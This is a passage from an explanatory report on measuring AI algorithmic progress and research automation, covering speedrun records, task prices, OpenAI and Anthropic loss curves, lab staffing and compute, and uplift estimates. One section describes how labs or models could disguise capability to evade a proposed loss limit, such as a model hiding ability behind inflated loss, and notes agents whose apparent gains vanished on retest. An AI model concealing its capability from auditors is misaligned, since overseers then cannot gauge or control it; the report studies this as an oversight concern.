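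The ratio probably differs in frontier models. A small model has little capacity for poor text, while a large one needs so much text that, with strict filtering, it would have to be trained on the same pages many times. Patel and Han also think that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure. They did not test synthetic data or RL tasks. Gains from synthetic data would look like algorithmic progress, although they come partly from compute that the usual count leaves out.

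### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed pretraining loss on a fixed collection of text, using eight H100s and a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. These rules exclude better data, distillation and larger scale. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

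That is about 6.5-fold a year, but much of the gain came from applying published research. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, and adaptations of existing work added a factor of 3.0. Ideas that originated in the contest added a factor of only 1.6.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* treats the contest as a record of progress since GPT-2 in 2019, which gives an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year. Better data would raise this to about 2.2-fold. The paper also finds that nearly all the savings came from using fewer operations, so training time in this contest is a good proxy for training compute.

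The contest's weakness is that contestants optimise for one small model. Its founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger sizes, and the contest can't detect innovations that help only at scale. Some ideas do transfer. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a procedure from the contest for adjusting parameters during training. The contest also covers only pretraining, and its pace may change just because more or fewer volunteers take part.

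In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare the cost of research by people and by AI agents. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran agents from the March 2026 record and added up what they spent on experiments and on running the models. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement, with agents achieving more on smaller budgets and people on larger ones.

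The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, compared with an estimated $250,000 of work that people had put into the contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their changes good enough to include in principle.

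These results are already out of date because METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and labs have released stronger models since. METR also tested agents working alone, while researchers normally work with them. It could not rule out that a model did well because its developer had trained it on the contest itself. If horizons grew many times longer on several such problems, including new ones, that would be early evidence that AI can find better algorithms cheaply, but not that labs had already sped up.

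### Falling prices per task

Prices are public from the day a model goes on sale, and tracking them requires no estimate of training compute. Analysts choose a benchmark score and find the least a customer must spend to reach it, which METR (2026) calls expenditure at fixed score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that this amount has fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which limits the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware costs. The remaining fall was around threefold a year.

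The price of a whole task is more informative than the price per token. Scher found that the price per token for a given capability had fallen much faster, by a median of 37-fold a year. But newer models often generate far more tokens to reach the same score, so the customer saves less than the fall in price per token would suggest.

Profit margins can distort either price, so a price war can be mistaken for rapid algorithmic progress. Suppose the price of a task falls tenfold in a year, computing gets 30% more cost-effective, and the lab goes from charging four times its costs to charging twice its costs. Algorithmic efficiency then accounts for a factor of 10 ÷ (1.3 × 2), or about 3.8.

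Prices also measure how efficiently a lab runs its models rather than how efficiently it trains them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that most of the threefold yearly gain comes from distilling ever better large models into small ones. If so, falling prices partly reflect the compute that labs put into the large models.

Using a training run that outsiders can repeat avoids the problem of margins. Byrnes uses nanochat, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold fall into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better-optimised code and 8-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold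 a year. Better learning algorithms alone account for about 1.3-fold a year.

Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, problems with connecting them reduce utilisation from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The lab may describe their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumed 60% throughout has already counted it as compute. Byrnes suspects that this inflates the guess of about fourfold a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in 2025. He admits that he has never trained a language model, so his suspicion is a weak reason to reject Amodei's figure, though it does justify asking what a lab's figure includes.

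### Lead time and reliability

Efficiency estimates arrive later than capability scores because they also require a figure for training compute. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a test could detect a doubling in the pace of capabilities within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases with no acceleration. Waiting about eight months, as in the earlier example, is safer. Prices and speedrun records appear sooner. METR's cost measure could give warning of better algorithms before they reach released models, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

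Controlled tests on small models give fairly consistent estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.6- to 2.2-fold a year, while most estimates for leading models are between 3- and 10-fold. The small tests leave out RL and much of the benefit of scale, and the larger estimates include gains from distillation and from training aimed at benchmarks. An observer should therefore follow one method over time, because a move from a 2-fold estimate by one method to a 10-fold estimate by another isn't evidence of acceleration.

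Even with a single method, only a large change is detectable for closed models. If each model's score has an error of 3 points and its compute estimate is off by a factor of four, the estimated efficiency growth between two models could be wrong by a factor of about nine. In the earlier example, doubling the pace of progress through algorithms alone requires efficiency to grow 144-fold a year instead of 6-fold. That is 24 times the usual growth and would stand out. A 30% acceleration requires only about 16-fold growth, or 2.6 times the usual growth, and could easily go unnoticed.

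The compute estimates may also all be wrong in the same direction, as Anthropic's December statement suggests. Overestimating every year by the same factor would leave the growth rate correct. But if an analyst had the 2025 figure right and put the 2026 figure four times too high, true efficiency growth of 6-fold would look like 1.5-fold, and the analyst would wrongly credit compute with most of the progress.

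## Reading published pretraining loss curves

Most efficiency estimates for leading models start from benchmark scores, which combine the effects of pretraining, RL and longer reasoning. Pretraining loss measures pretraining alone. Leading labs used to keep it secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI published a loss curve going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own in December.

### How loss depends on compute

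To calculate the loss, a lab runs the model over text kept out of training and records the probability the model gave each actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69, and a probability of 90% contributes 0.11. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI says that reasoning before answering does not lower the loss, as reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), so extra compute per answer can't be mistaken for better pretraining.

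For models that share the same methods and data, loss follows a scaling law:

L = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here L is the loss and C is the pretraining compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the part above the floor, and α sets how quickly compute shrinks it. Labs fit these constants to small training runs and use them to predict the loss of large ones. Better methods and data act roughly like extra compute.

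Suppose the loss floor E is 0.50, the compute exponent α is 0.15, and a lab's old methods gave a loss of 0.90 with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A later model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has a loss of 0.75. Ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10<sup>−0.15</sup> ≈ 0.708, so the old methods would have reached about 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.708 = 0.783. Compute therefore explains 0.117 of the 0.15 fall, and better methods or data explain the other 0.033.

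The same figures give the gain in efficiency. To reach 0.75 with the old methods, the lab would have needed (0.40 ÷ 0.25)<sup>1/0.15</sup> = 23 times as much compute. It used 10 times as much, so the new methods are 2.3 times as efficient.

An observer who sees only the two losses and their dates can't do this calculation. The table shows four ways to produce the same fall from 0.90 to 0.75.

| Compute used for the new model (FLOP) | Loss the old methods would have reached | Fall due to compute | Fall due to methods or data | Efficiency gain |
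|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.900 | 0 | 0.150 | 23-fold |
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.814 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 4.6-fold |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.783 | 0.117 | 0.033 | 2.3-fold |
| 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0 | None |

Even with the compute figure, the estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on the floor, E. If E were 0.40 instead of 0.50, the model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be only 1.1 times as efficient as the old one. If E were 0.60, it would be 10 times as efficient. A lab can estimate the floor from its own experiments, but outsiders can't.

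### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards and publishes OpenAI's figures as a first step. The data cover 13 models, tested on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is at 0.761, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model has reached 0.732.

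Nearly all of the fall in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876.

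For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the ratio is roughly 4 to 10, according to 机器之心.

AI contributed to the recent pretraining work. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that some researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra credited key insights to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said their own idea worked only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts show that Codex was useful, but not how much slower the work would have gone without it.

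Pachocki expects AI to contribute more to pretraining later. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before they began solving one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. He thinks a similar run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He bases this on the analogy with mathematics rather than on the loss curve, but the timing suggests that he does not think AI caused most of the 2026 fall in loss.

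### What could explain the break in 2026

The sevenfold ratio depends as much on the slow years as on the fast one. Differentiating the scaling law gives

yearly fall in loss = α × (L − E) × ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

With the example's constants and a loss of about 0.90, a fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to 1.4-fold annual growth in effective compute for pretraining. At a loss of about 0.82, the middle of the 2026 decline, a fall of 0.156 a year corresponds to 26-fold growth. The constants are invented, so neither figure is an estimate of OpenAI's actual growth. But 1.4-fold is far below the roughly 5-fold annual growth in frontier training compute alone during that period, while 26-fold is close to the 24-fold used as a normal rate in earlier examples.

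OpenAI may therefore have neglected pretraining while it put its extra compute into RL, then returned to it in 2026. Larger training runs could produce much of such a rebound even if the company's total compute grew no faster, but this could happen only once. With a floor of 0.60 instead of 0.50, however, the 2026 rate would correspond to more than 100-fold growth a year, which a return to normal could not explain.

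OpenAI's choice of model size complicates the comparison further. Labs often train smaller models on more text than would minimise loss for a given amount of compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the excess at up to 100-fold for frontier models. A lab that goes back to larger models can lower its loss with the same compute and methods.

Comparing only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra reduces this problem because it leaves out the models in between, which OpenAI may have kept small. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two releases and 0.067 a year between the last two, roughly four times as fast. Pretraining progress appears to have sped up considerably, though three models are limited evidence of a trend.

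Some of the fall may reflect the choice of test. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as a likely source of gains, and OpenAI measures loss only on code. A lab that trains on more code, or on code more like its own, will lower this loss more than its loss on other text. Similarly, Patel and Han avoided loss because they were comparing models trained on different collections of text.

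A change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss of an equally good model rises from 0.90 to 0.95. That would hide about two years of progress at the slow rate. The switch could make the curve look too flat in the years after GPT-4, but it can't explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

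The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than it sounds, because every model is tested on the same code and much of the sampling error cancels out.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss figures offer a partial check because they come from a different lab and different data. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 0.250 for Mythos Preview (April 2026), and later 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, though 机器之心 dates it to September. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two labs' curves are comparable, because each lab uses its own data and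 units.

Anthropic's released models support only a modest steepening of its loss curve, although 机器之心 describes the curve as having become much steeper in 2026. Loss fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 a year from then until Fable 5.2's release in November 2026, about 1.4 times as fast. The rate between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 was no higher. The steep part consists of three unreleased models, with losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. Their loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, but over only three months.

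A modest change in slope could still reflect a large change in effective compute, because the same progress lowers loss by less as loss approaches the floor. If Anthropic's floor were 0.20, effective compute for the released models would have grown 2.4 times as fast after February 2025 as before, on a log scale. With a floor of 0.10, the ratio would be 1.7. The curve therefore neither confirms nor contradicts METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace has doubled.

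One comparison in the data does suggest that methods improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279, against 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus four months earlier, although Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line and Opus was then its largest. Unless Anthropic trained Sonnet on far more text, the company's methods or data must have improved. But this happened in 2024, so it isn't evidence about the cause of a speed-up in 2026.

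For 2026, outsiders have Anthropic's statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and Kaplan's opinion. 机器之心 reports that he considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent capability growth, and loss a much better guide to capability than training compute. His view deserves some weight because he has seen the figures needed to settle the question for Anthropic, but he did not publish a compute figure for each point on the curve.

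### Kaplan's objections to loss as a measure

Kaplan values loss as a research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His post argues against Pachocki's proposal that labs agree not to go below certain losses until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Most of his objections to this limit also apply to using loss to explain an acceleration.

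His main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything RL adds. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them, with capability measured on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Losses can be compared only within one lab.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
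| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) adds that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. The same mismatch between loss and score appears in the newer Claude models. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while its loss fell by only 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points while its loss fell by 0.011.

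The table also shows that the same fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and capability rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points even without any progress in RL, but the actual gain was 27. METR likewise found no speed-up in capability scores comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore means far less than a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress. Researchers also understand the link between loss and capability less well than the scaling of loss itself. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that comparatively few have tried to predict success at mathematics or programming in the same way.

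Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily manipulate loss. A developer could change how it ends a training run, add other training objectives or let its data format drift from the test's. The loss would look worse, but the product would be just as good after RL. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite loss. They suggest that auditors read the training code and train a suspect model further to bring out hidden ability.

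Manipulation is a small problem for the curves already published, because no limit was in force when labs trained those models. If labs adopt a limit, they will have a reason to make loss look higher than it is, which could hide an acceleration in later curves. A limit could also push labs towards more RL, which is Kaplan's third objection. Capabilities would then keep rising while the curve flattened, as happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

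The problem that losses aren't comparable between labs is easier to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build one dataset for testing every company's models. Reporting loss per character of text instead of per token would also help, because it would remove the effect of different tokenisers.

### What would separate compute from algorithms

OpenAI's curve is good evidence that better pretraining contributed to progress in 2026, but weak evidence about whether the improvement came from compute or algorithms. Steady world chip supply doesn't rule out an increase in pretraining compute, since OpenAI could have moved chips to pretraining from other work.

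The most useful addition would be the compute behind each point. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A lab that wants to keep its absolute figures secret could publish ratios instead, such as how many times more pretraining compute GPT-6.2 Astra took than GPT-5.2. These ratios and the lab's own values for E and α would be enough to repeat the calculation in the example.

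A lab could also train two models with the same compute, one with last year's methods and data and one with this year's, and publish both losses. The models would have to be large, since some methods help mainly at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so scale would distort those measurements much less than it distorts comparisons across a decade.

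Without such data, the next year of the curve will provide some evidence. If OpenAI was catching up by moving compute back into pretraining, the fall in loss should slow once the available chips are in use. If AI labour is producing better methods, the fall could continue or get steeper. There is no sign of a slowdown yet, as the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

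### Lead time and reliability

A lab can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before RL and safety testing. In August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, about three months before it released Fable 5.2 in November with almost the same loss. Loss can therefore indicate better models a few months ahead if the lab publishes it promptly. OpenAI did not publish its loss promptly in 2026. The break that METR dates to February became public nine months later, on 22 November, when outsiders could already test most of the models involved.

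Pretraining loss is a fairly reliable measure of whether one lab's pretraining has improved, as long as the lab keeps the same test text and tokeniser. It is a much less reliable measure of how fast overall capability is growing, because it doesn't capture gains from RL. A curve of loss against date is almost useless by itself for identifying what caused an acceleration, but it becomes one of the best public indicators if the lab also discloses its compute and the constants of its scaling law.

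## Tracking staff, AI labour and research compute inside the labs

Pretraining loss can show that a lab's methods have improved, but finding out why requires data on the research inputs, mainly people, AI agents and chips for experiments. Labs keep records of all three. Lorica reports that METR's evaluators saw staffing data and employee surveys at Anthropic. Other outsiders depend on company filings, job adverts and whatever the labs choose to publish.

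### Hiring and pay

If AI is replacing researchers, a lab should need fewer of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting AI researchers team by team and leaving out product, sales and legal staff. Public sources rarely give this breakdown. Anthropic filed to go public in October (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which brings it under US securities rules that require a headcount where it is material to the business. But a fast-growing company's total depends heavily on how many salespeople and support staff it hires. Alphabet reports staff for the whole group rather than for Google DeepMind.

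An observer can use job titles on LinkedIn to separate researchers from salespeople, but less reliably from engineers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both give many employees the title "member of technical staff".

Job adverts reveal a lab's plans some months before new staff arrive. The mix of roles is more informative than the number of adverts, because one advert may fill ten posts or none. If agents are taking over routine programming, labs should advertise for fewer junior engineers relative to people who choose research directions. Pay may change too. Chan and colleagues suggest that a widening gap in researchers' performance, which salaries partly reflect, could mean that AI tools help some people far more than others. But the pay gap would also widen if rival labs were bidding for the same few stars.

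Even an exact count of researchers would be ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a simple formula for a lab's progress on algorithms, which Tadepalli also uses:

algorithmic progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Suppose AI doubles the effective labour in a lab whose research compute stays the same, making progress 2<sup>0.55</sup> = 1.46 times as fast. If AI does this by making every researcher twice as productive, an additional researcher contributes 46% more than before, so the lab has a reason to hire. If AI agents instead do the same work as the researchers and match the output of the whole staff, an additional researcher contributes 27% less than before (2<sup>−0.45</sup> = 0.73). The lab then has a reason to hire fewer people, even though AI has sped up its research by the same amount.

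Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is almost complete, because people will still do the tasks that limit overall progress. Headcount could therefore rise even if AI were contributing a lot, but labs with growing revenue would also hire if AI were contributing nothing. A fall in research staff at a rich lab that was still progressing quickly would be much stronger evidence of a large AI contribution, though it would probably come late.

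### Capital's share and researchers' time

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including headcount, for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences of that automation. The table covers the four that measure how a lab uses its people, money and chips.

| Metric | Expected change as AI does more of the research | What outsiders can see | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
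| Research headcount | May rise at first and fall later | Rough counts from LinkedIn and filings | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy |
| Researchers' use of time | Less coding, more directing of agents and checking of their work | Almost nothing | A change of company priorities |
| Distribution of compute | More goes to agents working inside the lab | Rough estimates based on spending | Customer demand, more efficient methods |
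| Capital's share of research spending | Rises | Seldom enough to calculate it | Larger training runs, dearer chips, waste |

Capital's share is the percentage of research and development spending, including pay, that goes to compute. If a lab spends $7 billion on this compute and $3 billion on pay and other costs, capital's share is 70%. Spending another $5 billion on running AI agents would raise the share to 80%, and so would spending it on a larger training run. A 30% increase in chip prices, about as large as the rise in rental prices in early 2026, would raise the share from 70% to 75% with no change in how the lab works.

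Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading capital's share together with the distribution of compute, which shows whether the money went to agents or to training. The share may soon be easier to estimate for public companies, because a US accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, requires their annual reports for 2027 onwards to show how much of each main expense, including research, is employee pay. The rest of the research expense will be an upper limit on spending on research compute.

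How researchers spend their time would be better evidence of automation, because it shows what people in a lab have stopped doing themselves. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies the activity on a researcher's screen, for example as writing code, running an experiment or reviewing an agent's work. It would miss ideas people have away from the computer, and employees may object to it. Labs would have to collect these records themselves, and outsiders could not reconstruct them.

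Companies may also have incentives to misreport their own figures. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company selling shares might instead want to overstate it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

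### How labs divide their compute

Chan and colleagues think third parties should start with headcount and the distribution of compute, because both can be estimated from public sources. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on compute for serving customers. Experiments and similar work took nearly two-thirds of the combined total, and the final training runs of released models took about 7%.

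Estimates for later years mostly cover all uses together. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined, a larger share than a year earlier. Estimates of research compute based on such totals could be far off. Suppose OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold in a year and it divided its chips roughly as it divided its spending. Compute for research and training would have grown 2.8-fold if the share serving customers rose from 29% to 50%, but 4.8-fold if that share fell to 15%.

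In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own compute, but they concern safety. A Korean summary by 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that safety research took 6% of the compute for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, and 12% of the compute for the part of that work that AI led. Neither figure separates experiments from final training runs, and the week could be untypical if a large run started or finished in it.

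Labs could publish the missing split without revealing their methods. Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). An auditor could check whether a lab had correctly categorised a random sample of its computing jobs.

### How much of the research AI does

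Anthropic also graded how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform, and says Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Campbell, 2026). 박 adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August 2026 and did none of it with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

A share of the work doesn't convert directly into a gain in speed. If the 26% refers to human working time, and people no longer spend any time on those tasks, the same staff could do 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be greater, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because someone has to check what it does. An AI model did the grading, so outsiders would need to test that grader before comparing labs. One month's result shows no trend, but if Anthropic repeats the measurement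 with the same method, a sudden rise would be good evidence that AI labour had increased.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gave a more detailed account in the same month and announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. 龙 gives the main figures in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

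Running time overstates useful work, since an agent that pursues a bad idea all day still counts as a full workday. Spending is another measure. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. These figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, or about $235 million a year for every 1,000 researchers. The true figure could be several times higher if the heaviest users far exceed $7,000, but the minimum is small compared with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. A lab can therefore add a lot of AI labour before the increase is noticeable in its total compute spending.

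The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher running them also rose, and in August 2026 it was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of agents, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute had also grown considerably. If each researcher has twice as many chips and runs twice as many experiments of the same size, the chips alone could explain the increase. The number of experiments per unit of research compute, along with the experiments' typical size, would show whether agents were helping researchers get more out of the same chips.

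Most of the growth in agents' work at OpenAI was in writing code, reviewing technical work, and launching and debugging runs. Deciding what to research remained a very small part of their work. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments, because other steps in research can become bottlenecks.

Models look more impressive on tests of individual skills. In one Anthropic test, models try to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. However, this test has a clear objective that a program can score. In another study, models proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen cases where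 the researcher could have done better.

### What eight times more code implies

The most widely discussed figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's average contributor merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

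He starts from a standard economic formula:

research output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1 − β</sup>

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI multiplies the code by *M* and leaves the other work unchanged, then

uplift = *M*<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

The exponent β represents diminishing returns. If β is one half, each doubling of the code multiplies research output by only 1.41, so an eightfold increase multiplies it by about 2.8.

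Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, because that was roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if they spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%. A lab that kept no record of its researchers' time before AI can now only guess at this share.

The result is much less sensitive to how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks as coding gets easier. In one version of the calculation, coding is 23 times as fast but takes 17% of working time, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time on it. In a version where coding is 4.8 times as fast and takes 83% of working time, the uplift is 2.91.

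The calculation may still overstate the uplift because code written with AI differs from earlier code:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of about 2.1.
- Researchers may produce code that nobody would previously have bothered to write, such as a web page for watching a long-running agent. Kwa suggests such code might be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.
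- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- Researchers may now spend more time coding than is good for their research, because they enjoy it more.
- The average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous year. It would rise if occasional contributors stopped, though Kwa doubts that this has happened.

Anthropic accepts that lines of code are a poor measure and that eightfold almost certainly exaggerates the real gain. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He thinks wordier code cannot explain most of the recent increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to eight times the old level in the second quarter of 2026. He assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as productive,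 the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

An uplift of 2.8 speeds up AI progress by a factor of less than 2.8, because experiments still need chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress would be 2.8<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.8 times as fast if research compute stays on trend. In the earlier example, algorithms account for 56% of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress would be about 43% faster. Doubling the overall pace through AI labour alone would take an uplift of more than 6. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its pace is therefore consistent with Kwa's estimate.

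### Surveys and controlled trials

Researchers' own estimates tend to be higher. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent at Anthropic reported that AI had multiplied their output by four. Kwa reports that a METR survey of a wider range of engineers and researchers found an average of about two.

A 2025 controlled trial is the main reason to doubt such answers. METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. The same bias would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to 2.8-fold, very close to Kwa's calculation. That may be a coincidence, because nobody has shown that the bias is the same at Anthropic or that it stayed the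 same as people gained experience with AI.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used tools from February to June 2025 and METR expected by early 2026 that newer tools were making developers faster. A second trial, begun in August 2025, was meant to measure the change. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, those ten took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

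METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably underestimated the gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit developers who disliked working without AI. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

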